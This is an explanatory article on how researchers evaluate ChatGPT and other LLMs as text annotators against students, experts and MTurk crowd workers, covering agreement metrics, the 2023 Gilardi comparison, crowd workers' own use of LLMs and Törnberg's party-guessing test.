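# ChatGPT as a text annotator in political science and communication research

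## How researchers label text, and how labels are judged

Text annotation means assigning each text in a collection to a category that a researcher has defined. Social scientists also call it coding or labelling. Political science and communication research rely heavily on it because much of what they study is text, such as speeches, party manifestos, court decisions, news reports and social media posts. Once each text has a label, researchers can put the labels in a table and analyze them with ordinary statistics, such as averages and regressions.

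For a long time, people did most of the labelling that required understanding the text. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and answers written instructions. Within months researchers were using it to label texts, and in an early comparison it reportedly did better than workers hired online. Researchers have disputed ever since whether LLMs can replace human labellers. Much of the dispute is about older questions of how people label texts and how to tell a good label from a bad one.

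Most of what follows uses an example from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). The study used a collection of 2.6 million tweets from January 2020 to April 2021 about content moderation, the screening and removal of posts by platforms. One task was to label tweets by their stance on Section 230, an American law that protects websites from legal responsibility for what their users post. With these labels, a researcher can report what share of the tweets opposed the law, plot how that share changed from month to month, or test whether one party's supporters opposed it more than the other's. Quantities computed from labels are called downstream estimates, and researchers usually care more about these than about the label on any single tweet.

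### Codebooks, coders and classifiers

A codebook is the set of written instructions that defines the categories and explains how to apply them. The one for the stance task was short, with a few lines of background on Section 230 and an instruction to read each tweet carefully and classify its stance towards the law as positive, negative or neutral. The same team's codebook for deciding whether a tweet is about content moderation covered awkward cases in more detail. It classed a tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter had flagged as "disputed" as irrelevant, because the tweet was an example of moderated content and did not discuss moderation. Without that rule, two sensible people could easily have labelled it differently. The stance codebook has no such rule for a tweet whose author wants Congress to amend Section 230 but keep it, so the coder has to decide.

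A fuller codebook settles such questions with examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses one to score how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 to 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" gets a 0. Preparing for this week's Friday tutorial by reading all the materials gets a 1, because "all the materials" is still vague. A goal that names the five assigned articles gets a 2.

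Money and time mostly determine who applies the codebook. Trained coders are students, research assistants or experts who label texts after instruction by the researchers. Gilardi and colleagues, for example, trained three political science students, who worked independently of one another. Researchers generally regard such labels as the best available, but they are slow and expensive to get. The Manifesto Project is the extreme case, with country experts having put every sentence of nearly 4,000 party manifestos, issued since 1945 in more than 50 countries, into one of 56 categories. A single expert labelled each manifesto. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, think it unlikely that anyone will ever collect these data again from scratch, which means that nobody can check them by repeating the work. The categories date from the 1980s and include none for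 immigration policy, and it is far too late to add one.

Crowd workers, who are hired online by the task through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), are the cheaper option. To fill the immigration gap for one election, Benoit and colleagues cut the 2010 manifestos of eight British parties into 7,070 sentences and paid crowd workers 15 cents for every ten they judged. They collected 22,228 judgments in five hours for $360. Crowd workers need supervision and simple instructions. In the main part of the study, workers had to pass a test of ten sentences with known answers before they could start, and lost the job if their score on further hidden test sentences fell below 80%. Benoit and colleagues did not ask the crowd to use the 56 categories, because they saw no way to explain such a complex scheme clearly to thousands of strangers.

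Even a crowd is too expensive for millions of texts, so researchers have used supervised classifiers. A supervised classifier is a model, such as BERT, trained on human labels for one task. It learns from a few thousand labelled texts which patterns of wording go with which label, then labels the rest at very little cost. In the Section 230 work, the researchers had the students label 2,382 of the 2.6 million tweets because a classifier needed about that many to learn from. The drawback is that each new question requires people to label a few thousand more texts, because a classifier trained on stances towards Section 230 is of little use for stances on gun control.

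### Labelling with ChatGPT

Törnberg (2025), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, points out that an LLM does not need large sets of training data because it works from instructions in ordinary language. The researcher sends the model a prompt, which contains the instructions and the text, and the model returns a label. The labelling is zero-shot if the prompt gives only instructions, and few-shot if it also includes a few labelled examples.

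Gilardi and colleagues kept their prompt simple. They gave ChatGPT the codebook they had written for their students, without adapting it, and sent one tweet at a time with the words "Here's the tweet I picked, please label it as", followed by the choice of labels. They started a new session for each tweet so that earlier tweets could not influence the labels of later ones. Many researchers have since written more elaborate prompts that give the model a role ("you are an expert in educational assessment") or have it reason step by step before choosing a label.

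An LLM produces a label by predicting how the prompt continues. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. When the prompt is an instruction to classify a goal as specific or vague, the probable continuations are "specific" and "vague", and whichever one the model picks is the label. Fang and colleagues warn that the most likely continuation need not be the correct label.

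Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 it always takes the most probable token. At higher values it sometimes takes a less probable one, so the same tweet can get a different label on a second run. Gilardi and colleagues used both 1, the default, and 0.2. Fang and colleagues note that output can still vary a little at 0, for reasons such as how the provider's servers schedule their work.

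Researchers can reach the model through the chat window or the application programming interface (API). In the chat window, the user types or pastes a text and reads the reply. This works for trying out a codebook on ten tweets but is impractical for ten thousand, and it gives the researcher little control over settings. With the API, a short program sends each text to a named model at a chosen temperature and stores the reply. The program can also force the reply into a fixed format. Otherwise the model may answer "2", "two" or "this conversation scores a 2", and someone then has to make the answers consistent. A commercial API sends the texts to the provider, which can be a legal problem if the texts contain personal data.

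Researchers are excited about ChatGPT as an annotator because it is cheap. Gilardi and colleagues paid less than a third of a cent per label for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. They put that at about one thirtieth of the cost on MTurk, which implies roughly 9 cents for a crowd worker's label. At those rates, labelling each of the 2.6 million tweets once would cost about 234,000 dollars on MTurk and less than 7,800 dollars with the model. Prices per token have fallen since, and OpenAI halves them for researchers who submit texts in bulk and can wait up to 24 hours. These figures exclude the time researchers spend learning the tools, writing and testing prompts, and checking the results. Fang and colleagues think that labelling by hand can still be cheaper for a small project.

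### Reliability and validity

Cheap labels are useful only if they are reliable and valid. Labels are reliable if repeated labelling gives the same result, whether by a second coder, the same coder a month later or another run of a model. They are valid if they measure the concept the researcher has in mind.

Labels can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose a program marks every tweet that contains both "Section 230" and "repeal" as negative towards the law. It will give the same labels every time, whoever runs it. But it will also mark "repeal Section 230 and the internet as we know it is finished" as negative, although the writer is defending the law. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, see a general tension between reliability and validity. Mechanical rules such as keyword counts are trivial to replicate but usually miss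 part of the concept being measured, while rules that leave more to the reader's judgment capture the concept better but let readers disagree.

Averages can be reliable and valid even when the individual labels behind them are unreliable. Two crowd workers may well disagree about a sentence, but if their errors do not lean in one direction, they cancel out when many judgments are averaged. Benoit and colleagues compare this to fairgoers guessing the weight of an ox, where the average guess is closer to the true weight than the typical guess is. Their party positions on immigration, built from thousands of crowd judgments, correlated at 0.96 with an independent survey of experts. When they repeated the exercise two months later, they got nearly the same positions. That is good enough for a researcher who needs the position of a thousand-sentence manifesto, but not for one who needs to know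 what a particular tweet meant.

Collecting more labels helps only when the errors fall randomly on either side, which is a problem of reliability. If the errors fall mostly on one side, the problem is validity, and more labels of the same kind will repeat the same errors.

Fang and colleagues give a small example of consistent error. They had an LLM score ten student goals at temperature 0, using a brief prompt that barely defined "specific". The model's scores matched the experts' on three goals and were exactly one point too high on the other seven. In its explanation for one of the seven, the model described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", so two neighbouring concepts had got mixed into the score. Running the model again at the same setting would very probably have produced the same seven errors. Consistency is easy to get from a language model and is weak evidence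 that the labels are right. A prompt that defined the concept properly brought the scores close to the experts'.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually measure validity by comparing labels with a set of reference labels, often called the gold standard, which they treat as correct for scoring. Trained coders make most reference labels. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of texts whose label matches the reference label.

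Accuracy is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tweets are positive, meaning that they defend Section 230. A labeller that finds 25 of them and wrongly marks 25 other tweets as positive is 95% accurate, even though it misses half the positive tweets.

| | Reference: positive | Reference: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Labelled negative | 25 | 925 | 950 |
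| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The labels match the reference on 25 + 925 = 950 tweets, so accuracy is 95%. A labeller who marked every tweet negative without reading any of them would also score 95%. Researchers often label rare categories like this one. For example, about 96% of the sentences in the manifestos that Benoit and colleagues used had nothing to do with immigration.

Precision and recall look only at the category of interest. Precision is the share of texts marked positive that are positive, here 25 out of 50, or 0.5. Recall is the share of positives that the labeller finds, again 25 out of 50. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

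F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so marking every tweet positive would give a low F1, with perfect recall but a precision of 0.05. An F1 of 0.5 describes this labeller much more fairly than 95% accuracy does. When there are more than two categories, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the average, called macro F1.

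How much labelling error is acceptable depends on what the researcher wants to compute. Here the labeller marked 50 tweets as positive and 50 are positive, so the misses and false alarms happen to balance and the estimated share of positive tweets is exactly right. But an analysis of who defends the law would be wrong, because half of the people it counted as defenders would be misidentified.

### Percent agreement and Krippendorff's alpha

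Researchers measure reliability by comparing two or more sets of labels for the same texts, so they don't need reference labels. One measure is percent agreement, the share of texts on which two coders chose the same label. Like accuracy, it can be misleadingly high when a category is rare. If two coders each mark 10 of 100 tweets as positive, and 5 of those tweets are the same, they agree on 5 positives and 85 negatives, or 90% of the tweets. But each coder marked only half of the tweets that the other considered positive as positive.

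Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is 10 tweets in 100, or 0.10. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from both coders' pooled 200 labels, 20 positive and 180 negative, differ. This is 2 × 20 × 180 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.181, or about 0.45. If each coder had marked 50 tweets as positive, with 45 in common, they would still have agreed on 90%, but the expected disagreement would have been about 0.50 and alpha would have been 0.80.

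A Krippendorff's alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means that coders disagree more than expected by chance. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) sets out the thresholds that Klaus Krippendorff suggested. By convention, 0.80 or more is satisfactory, values from 0.67 up to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. The measure works with any number of coders and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can treat a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 0 and 1. Some studies report Cohen's kappa, a similar chance-corrected measure for two coders.

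The second example is realistic. Nakamura and colleagues had three coders apply codebooks to samples of 100 texts from 14 published studies. In four of the samples, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though the coders agreed more than 85% of the time. In such samples, alpha can also change noticeably when a single label changes. If one coder in the example above changes one label, so that the two now share 6 positives, alpha rises from 0.45 to 0.52. A low alpha on a rare category in a small sample is therefore a reason to look at more texts before blaming the coders.

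### What the reference labels are worth

Alpha measures how much coders agree, but two students with the same training may agree because they share the same misreading. Accuracy and F1 compare labels with a "correct answer", which in most studies is another set of human labels. Gilardi and colleagues measure accuracy as agreement with their students, and only on texts where both students chose the same label. This is a reasonable way to get a clean reference, but it leaves out the texts that people found hard. Their attempts to have people label stance, topic and policy frames in news articles did not succeed, so they had no reference labels for scoring ChatGPT on those tasks.

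Reference labels also contain mistakes, because people get tired and click the wrong box. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to read the cases where the model and the reference disagree before deciding which label is wrong. Reading them does not always settle the question. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a mismatch alone cannot show whether the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and codebook allow both labels.

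If the students' labels are correct by definition, no model can score higher than the students, because it is marked wrong whenever it correctly labels a tweet they misread.

Researchers can occasionally check labels against a fact outside the text. Benoit and colleagues had crowd workers score 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on subsidies for coal mines, then checked the scores against how each speaker voted. The scores predicted every vote. But people who tweet about Section 230 never vote on it, and it is hard to imagine an equivalent of a vote for framing or tone. Researchers must usually choose among the readings of students, experts, a crowd, or the researcher who wrote the codebook. If all of these are imperfect, it is unclear what a machine's labels should be checked against.

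## The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with crowd workers

Gilardi and colleagues compared labels from ChatGPT and from crowd workers on MTurk with labels from their own students, which they used as the standard. They posted a first draft with one dataset in March 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the full comparison in July, with four datasets and new figures. ChatGPT's labels were much closer to the students' than the crowd workers' were. How far this result generalizes depends on how the team scored the labels and which crowd workers it hired.

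### Texts, tasks and labellers

The four datasets contained 6,183 English texts. The students had already labelled three of the sets for an earlier project. The team added the fourth, a small set of tweets from January 2023, in case the older texts were in ChatGPT's training data.

| Texts | Number | Tasks | ChatGPT's accuracy on relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on content moderation, 2020–2021 | 2,382 | Relevance, stance, topic, problem/solution frames, policy frames | 70% |
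| News articles on content moderation, 2020–2021 | 1,606 | Relevance, problem/solution frames | 81% |
| Tweets by members of the US Congress, 2017–2022 | 1,856 | Relevance, policy frames | 83% |
| Tweets on content moderation, January 2023 | 339 | Relevance, problem/solution frames | 59% |

In the relevance task, the labeller decides whether a text is about content moderation or, for the tweets from Congress, about politics. The stance task concerns Section 230. The topic task has six categories, including the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts and requests to Twitter's help center. The last two tasks concern framing, the angle from which a text presents an issue. In the simpler one, the labeller decides whether a text treats content moderation as a problem (for example, because it restricts free speech), as a solution (for example, because it protects people from hate speech) or as neither.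 The harder one has fourteen policy frames, such as economy, morality, and security and defense.

Two of the three students and two crowd workers labelled each text. The crowd workers had to be in the United States and have at least 50 approved jobs and an approval rate above 90%. They also had to be "Masters", a group of workers selected by Amazon. No worker could label more than a fifth of the texts for a task.

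The team used gpt-3.5-turbo through the API between March and May 2023 and gave it the same codebook as the human annotators. They ran it twice at temperature 1 and twice at 0.2, so each text received four labels from ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT's lead

On average, ChatGPT's labels matched the students' about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers' labels. ChatGPT beat the crowd workers on most tasks. Two crowd workers gave the same text the same label 56% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and, for two runs of ChatGPT, 91% at temperature 1 and 97% at temperature 0.2. ChatGPT was also about thirty times cheaper than the crowd workers.

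The lowest relevance score, 59% on the tweets from 2023, is poor for a question with two possible answers, since random guessing would get about 50%. Gilardi and colleagues traced the errors to tweets about the suspension of particular users, which ChatGPT often misclassified. They attributed this to the lack of examples of such tweets in the prompt.

Memorization would also produce a fall roughly like this one, from 70% on old tweets to 59% on new ones. Researchers call this problem contamination, where a model scores too well because its training data included the test texts or their labels. Contamination is an unlikely explanation here because ChatGPT did much better than the crowd on the other task with the 2023 tweets, and it could hardly have memorized the students' labels. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, list those labels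 as not available online before September 2021, when the model's training data ended.

Gilardi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT "may already be a superior approach" to crowd work on platforms such as MTurk. But they had tested only one model, on English texts, with no labelled examples in the prompt, and they listed other languages, other models and step-by-step reasoning as questions for further research.

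### The texts that divided the students

The students agreed on 79% of the texts on average, and the team measured accuracy only on those. The comparison is fair because ChatGPT and the crowd workers were scored on the same texts, but leaving out the rest can make both look more accurate than they are.

Suppose two students label 1,000 tweets and agree on 790, and ChatGPT matches them on 70% of those, or 553. The other 210 have no reference label. ChatGPT's accuracy on the full sample would be 76% if it labelled all 210 correctly and 55% if it got them all wrong. The true figure is probably nearer 55%, because tweets that divide two trained students are likely to be hard for a model too, and some may have no correct label. A researcher who sends millions of tweets to ChatGPT can't leave out the difficult fifth, because nobody knows which tweets those are until two people have labelled them.

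Gilardi and colleagues stress that their test was hard. They had invented most of the categories for their own research, some tasks had many categories, and the students often disagreed with one another on some tasks. ChatGPT's lead over the crowd tended to be larger on tasks where the students agreed less (a correlation of −0.37), which the researchers took as a possible sign that the model's advantage grows as tasks become more complex.

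The first part of this answer is convincing, because a model that does well on categories made up for one project is more useful than one that does well on a standard benchmark. The correlation is weaker evidence. With only eleven combinations of dataset and task, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The scoring rule also excluded the most texts where the students disagreed most, so the team scored the hardest tasks on the most heavily filtered samples.

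### Two runs of one model

Gilardi and colleagues use "intercoder agreement" for two different measures. For the students and crowd workers, it is the agreement between two people, while for ChatGPT it is the agreement between two runs of the same model with the same prompt.

If two students independently give a tweet the same label, that is some evidence that the codebook explains the category clearly to different readers. Running ChatGPT twice is more like having one student label the same tweets again after forgetting the first round. High agreement between the two runs shows only that ChatGPT is consistent, and a program that marked every tweet as irrelevant would reach 100% agreement.

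ChatGPT's scores on the 2023 tweets suggest that its runs can agree with each other often and still make many errors. Its relevance labels were wrong for 41% of the tweets on which the students agreed. If its two runs at the lower temperature agreed on this task as often as they did on average, they gave the same wrong label to roughly 40% of those tweets.

The problem is clearest with temperature, a setting researchers can lower to raise this kind of agreement. Much of the same team reran the tasks with several more models and larger versions of the four datasets (9,777 texts) in *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2023). When they lowered the temperature of HuggingChat, a free chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model, from 0.9 to 0.2, agreement between its runs rose from 47% to 85%. Accuracy generally held up or improved, but on the task of judging whether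 the 2020–2021 tweets were relevant, it fell as agreement rose, for both HuggingChat and GPT-3.5.

A different model, or the same model with a reworded codebook, would be a closer equivalent of a second coder than a rerun is. Other researchers soon tested rewording, using Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement. Researchers can use the 97% figure to judge whether rerunning a script will change the results, but it is not a reason to prefer ChatGPT to two students who agree 79% of the time. The case for ChatGPT therefore rests on accuracy and cost.

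### Which crowd workers?

The "MTurk" results in the comparison come from workers hired in one particular way, and researchers who specialize in crowd work objected to several parts of it. As He and colleagues point out, the Masters filter does little to select good workers. They add that experienced researchers release a job in batches, check each batch, dismiss people who do badly, and collect many labels per text and combine them. Benoit and colleagues, for example, had used tests and dismissals in 2016. Gilardi and colleagues collected two labels per text, scored them without combining them, and did not remove poor workers along the way.

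Zeyu He and colleagues ran a labeling job that they thought the critics would accept. They divided 200 abstracts of biomedical papers published in 2022 or later into 3,177 segments, and workers sorted each segment into one of five categories, such as background, method or finding. To qualify, workers needed at least 3,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 98%, and then had to watch a tutorial and label a practice abstract. The researchers split the qualified workers into two groups with differently designed web pages and collected 20 labels per segment from each group. After every batch of 50 abstracts, they dismissed workers whose labels looked careless. A pathologist who had helped design the categories supplied the reference labels.

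Even so, most of the workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time, close to the rate expected from random guessing among five categories. The most common of the 20 labels for each segment was correct 48% of the time for one group and 44% for the other. GPT-4, the successor to the model that Gilardi and colleagues had used, was correct 83.6% of the time.

More careful processing brought the crowd's accuracy close to GPT-4's. He and colleagues discarded every label from workers they had ever dismissed, then combined the rest with an algorithm that estimates each worker's reliability and gives more weight to the reliable ones. This raised accuracy to 81.5% for the group that used the more sophisticated page. When they added GPT-4's labels to the same pool, as if they came from one more worker, accuracy reached 87.5%, higher than that of the crowd or GPT-4 alone.

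The 81.5% is the best result from 48 combinations of web page, cleaning rule and algorithm, and most of the others did far worse. The same algorithm scored only 52% on the same group's labels when those of dismissed workers were left in. No algorithm scored above 67.5% on the other group's labels. He and colleagues could identify the best combination because they had the pathologist's label for every segment. A researcher who hires crowd workers because no such labels exist would have to guess which combination to trust.

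The crowd's accuracy varied by 37 points depending on what the researchers did with the labels, more than the 25 points by which ChatGPT led in the earlier study, so it makes little sense to treat MTurk's accuracy as fixed. However, these results come from biomedical abstracts, so they cannot show how a better crowd would have done on political tweets about Section 230.

Tests of more models by Alizadeh and colleagues also suggest that the crowd workers in the Zurich team's data were easy to outperform. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat them on all eleven tasks, but much weaker models often beat them too. HuggingChat did so on eight tasks, and the smaller of two versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 did so on six, although the researchers advise against using that version at all. As before, they measured accuracy on the texts where the students agreed. They also recommend that anyone with a new dataset or task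 first label at least 100 texts by hand to check the model, however well it has done elsewhere.

The cost argument holds up better. Per abstract, Zeyu He and colleagues paid about $17 for 40 workers and 61 cents for ten runs of GPT-4. The $17 excludes the time they spent checking work and answering complaints from people they had dismissed. A good crowd pipeline takes a lot of skilled labor. Most social scientists would probably have done something closer to what Gilardi and colleagues did, and for them the comparison was realistic.

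### The workers' reply

The March draft got wide press coverage, much of it about machines replacing the people who label data. Members of Turkopticon, an organization of MTurk workers, responded within about a week. Turkopticon began as a website for reviewing employers on the platform.

Turkopticon's *Beware the Hype* (2023) objects that the draft covered only tweets and had not been peer reviewed. The published article had passed review and included news articles, which at least partly answered both objections. The workers' other arguments have held up better. They noted that ChatGPT itself depends on people who judge whether its output is sensible and inoffensive, so human labelling had moved to an earlier stage rather than disappeared. They also complained that employers blame bad results on bots or "low skill" workers when the employers' own task design may be at fault.

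The experiment by He and colleagues only partly supports that complaint. The design of the page and the handling of the labels greatly affected the final accuracy. But many workers did badly under both designs, despite a tutorial, clear instructions and pay that the researchers estimate at more than $10 an hour. Careful employers could find good workers on MTurk in 2023, but they had to pick them out from many careless ones.

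Turkopticon worried more broadly that studies like this one present workers as "costs to be cut" and overlook what they know. Gilardi and colleagues described their results as a potential threat to part of MTurk's business. They did not examine what the workers might have contributed if asked about the codebook, and counting matching labels cannot measure this.

### Crowd workers who use LLMs

By the summer of 2023, researchers could no longer safely assume that crowd workers were doing the work themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers a dollar each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They had summaries of the same abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, so they could train a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. It flagged 15 of the 46 new summaries (33%) under a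 stricter setting and 21 (46%) under a looser one. None of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything was among those 15, which is reassuring about false alarms.

The sample had only 44 workers, so the true share could well have been 20% or 60%. A larger follow-up on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, had similar results. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that about a third of 168 workers had used an LLM for the same task. In a second round with 720 workers, the share was 28% without any countermeasures. It fell to 16% when the researchers asked people not to use LLMs and showed the abstract as an image, which workers could not copy. Of 31 workers who had almost certainly used an LLM, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

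Writing a summary is laborious, and a chatbot saves most of the work. Labelling a tweet takes one click, and pasting the tweet into ChatGPT may take longer than reading it. These estimates are therefore weak evidence of how many workers used LLMs for labelling. It is also unlikely that many did so in Gilardi and colleagues' study. If most of the crowd had pasted the tweets into ChatGPT, their labels would have resembled ChatGPT's, and its accuracy could hardly have exceeded theirs by 25 points.

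Two years later the situation on MTurk was much worse. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted to using an LLM, who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something into every open question. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (84%). About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been the same person. The flags are indirect evidence, and someone who answers yes to every question would also trigger one, but only very large errors could explain the gap between the platforms.

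The survey also included a multiple-choice question to check whether participants had understood a paragraph. The commercial chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried, including ChatGPT 5, all answered it correctly, but participants flagged for LLM use got it right only 67% of the time, against 91% for everyone else. Xu and Malkin suspect that the flagged participants had a chatbot write their open-ended answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions at random. Because labelling is also multiple choice, labels collected from such workers would be worse than ChatGPT's and cost more.

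Researchers have been slow to notice that crowd workers use LLMs, or at least to act on it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey in which 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers had seen answers they took to be LLM-generated. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. Six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data like any others.

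These problems make crowd labels a weaker check on a model. Even a poor model will beat workers who click at random, and if workers use the model themselves, high agreement between the two doesn't show that the model's labels are correct.

### The closure of MTurk

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for MTurk on July 30, 2026, and closed the service permanently on September 30. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) give the closing date and deal mainly with final payments and refunds. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) found no official reason for the closure beyond a reference to an "assessment".

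There is little evidence that ChatGPT put crowd workers out of work. Doubts about the quality of MTurk data predate ChatGPT, and Gilardi and colleagues mention them in their introduction. Many academics had already moved to Prolific. Krista Pawloski, an organizer with Turkopticon, described years of decline in which Amazon invested little and workers left for competitors. The Next Web also cited the 2023 estimate of LLM use, under a heading that said nearly half the workers were using AI, but the estimate came from 44 people writing summaries, too small a basis for that claim. Meanwhile, the market for human labels has grown. Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor recruit people, often experts, to produce training data and charge far more than a few cents a task.

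The loss was considerable for some of the workers. Kauffman took up the work full-time after an illness made working from home necessary. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) accuses Amazon of abandoning people after profiting from their low pay.

Because of the closure, nobody can repeat the 2023 comparison with the same pool of workers. Researchers would have to hire through Prolific or a similar service, where far more people seem to do the work themselves. These workers might well come closer to the students than the Masters did in 2023, but they would also be compared with a much stronger model than GPT-3.5.

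## Guessing a politician's party from a tweet

Petter Törnberg, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, avoided the problem of imperfect reference labels by choosing a question with a known answer. People and models read a politician's tweet and guessed which of two parties the author belonged to. Törnberg could score every guess against the politician's actual party, which is public record, whereas Gilardi and colleagues had scored ChatGPT against their students' labels. A model could therefore score higher than the experts.

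Known answers also make the comparison with supervised classifiers fairer. A classifier trained on students' labels learns their mistakes too. If the same students supply the reference labels, repeating those mistakes counts as correct.

*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) came out in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. An expanded version, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, appeared online in 2024 and in print in December 2025. GPT-4 guessed the party correctly for 93.4% of the American tweets, compared with 86.0% for the majority vote of three experts. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could use political background knowledge to interpret a short text, but much weaker evidence that it could apply a researcher's codebook.

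### The 500 American tweets

The tweets came from *The Twitter parliamentarian database* (van Vliet, Törnberg and Uitermark, 2020), which covers parliamentarians in 26 countries. For the American test, Törnberg used tweets that US senators posted in the two months before the election of November 3, 2020. He removed retweets, replies, tweets with links and tweets of fewer than 100 characters. He then randomly selected 250 tweets by Republicans and 250 by Democrats from the rest, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

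Some tweets are easy to classify because they praise Donald Trump or attack the other party. Others require detailed knowledge, such as where the parties stood on a local airport in Oklahoma. A few are almost impossible to classify, such as one in which a senator mourns a dead friend.

The prompt gave GPT-4 (version gpt-4-0314) the dates and the two parties, and asked for "an educated guess" based on its knowledge of US politics. The model had to guess even if a tweet contained too little information. The crowd workers and experts got the same instructions.

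Ten MTurk workers labelled each tweet. All lived in the United States and held MTurk's Masters qualification. They worked in batches of 50 with four control questions, such as a tweet containing "If one thing is certain, I am a Democrat!" Anyone who failed a control question had all their answers rejected. In a trial without strict quality control, the workers had done no better than chance. According to the preprint, Törnberg also rejected workers whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A researcher can do that only when the correct answers are already known, so this crowd was probably more accurate than most.

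The three experts had PhDs in political science or related fields. Törnberg included them as a reasonable upper limit on human performance, but that limit seems too low. The preprint had used two experts and noted that neither worked specifically on US politics, so people who follow the Senate for a living might well have scored higher.

Törnberg also trained two supervised classifiers on 5,000 messages from each party, none of them in the test set. One was BERT, which uses the context of each word. The other was Naive Bayes, a much simpler method that ignores word order and adds up how strongly each word is associated with either party.

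| Labeller | Accuracy | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 467 |
| Experts, majority of three | 86.0% | 430 |
| MTurk, most common of ten answers | 85.4% | 427 |
| Experts, average | 83.0% | 415 |
| BERT | 80.8% | 404 |
| MTurk, average | 80.4% | 402 |
| Naive Bayes | 79.2% | 396 |

GPT-4 made 33 errors, compared with 70 for the experts by majority vote, a difference too large to be due to chance. Törnberg read through the errors and found no case where the human coders agreed on the right answer and GPT-4 got it wrong.

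The article also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.982 for GPT-4, which measures how consistent its labels are when the wording of the instructions changes slightly. With two equally common categories, chance disagreement is about 0.5, so an alpha of 0.982 means two versions of the prompt gave different labels for roughly 0.9% of the tweets, or four or five in 500. This is a harder test than running an identical prompt twice, but it measures only consistency.

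### Pooling the crowd's answers

The average MTurk worker classified 402 tweets correctly. Using the most common of ten answers for each tweet raised this to 427, three fewer than the experts' majority vote and twelve more than the average expert. So crowd workers can come close to experts on a task like this, although ten answers cost ten times as much as one.

Taking the majority answer would have improved accuracy much more if the workers' errors had been unrelated. With each worker right 80.4% of the time, the majority of ten would then have been right about 98% of the time. It was right only 85.4% of the time because many workers were wrong about the same tweets. The experts had the same problem on a smaller scale. Each was right 83% of the time, so with unrelated errors the majority of three would have been right about 92% of the time, but it was right 86% of the time.

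In the preprint, the experts, the crowd workers and GPT-4 all guessed "Democrat" more often than "Republican", and the crowd workers did so significantly more than the other two. This is part of the explanation, because pooling the workers' guesses cannot remove a lean that most of them share.

Pooling people's judgments has helped with a similar task on Reddit. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked five people to judge from a sample of comments whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats. Individually, they were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time.

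### A tweet about Down syndrome

In one of Törnberg's examples, a senator tweeted that Down Syndrome Awareness Month raises awareness of what it means to have Down syndrome, and that people with the condition "play a vital role in our lives and communities". Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it. Törnberg thinks they probably associated Democrats with support for minority rights.

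GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican". When Törnberg asked why, it replied that Republicans often stress awareness of disabilities and that this is sometimes connected to their opposition to abortion. In American politics, opponents of abortion often bring up Down syndrome because some women end a pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis. A reader who doesn't know this would see the tweet as a kind message with no sign of the author's party.

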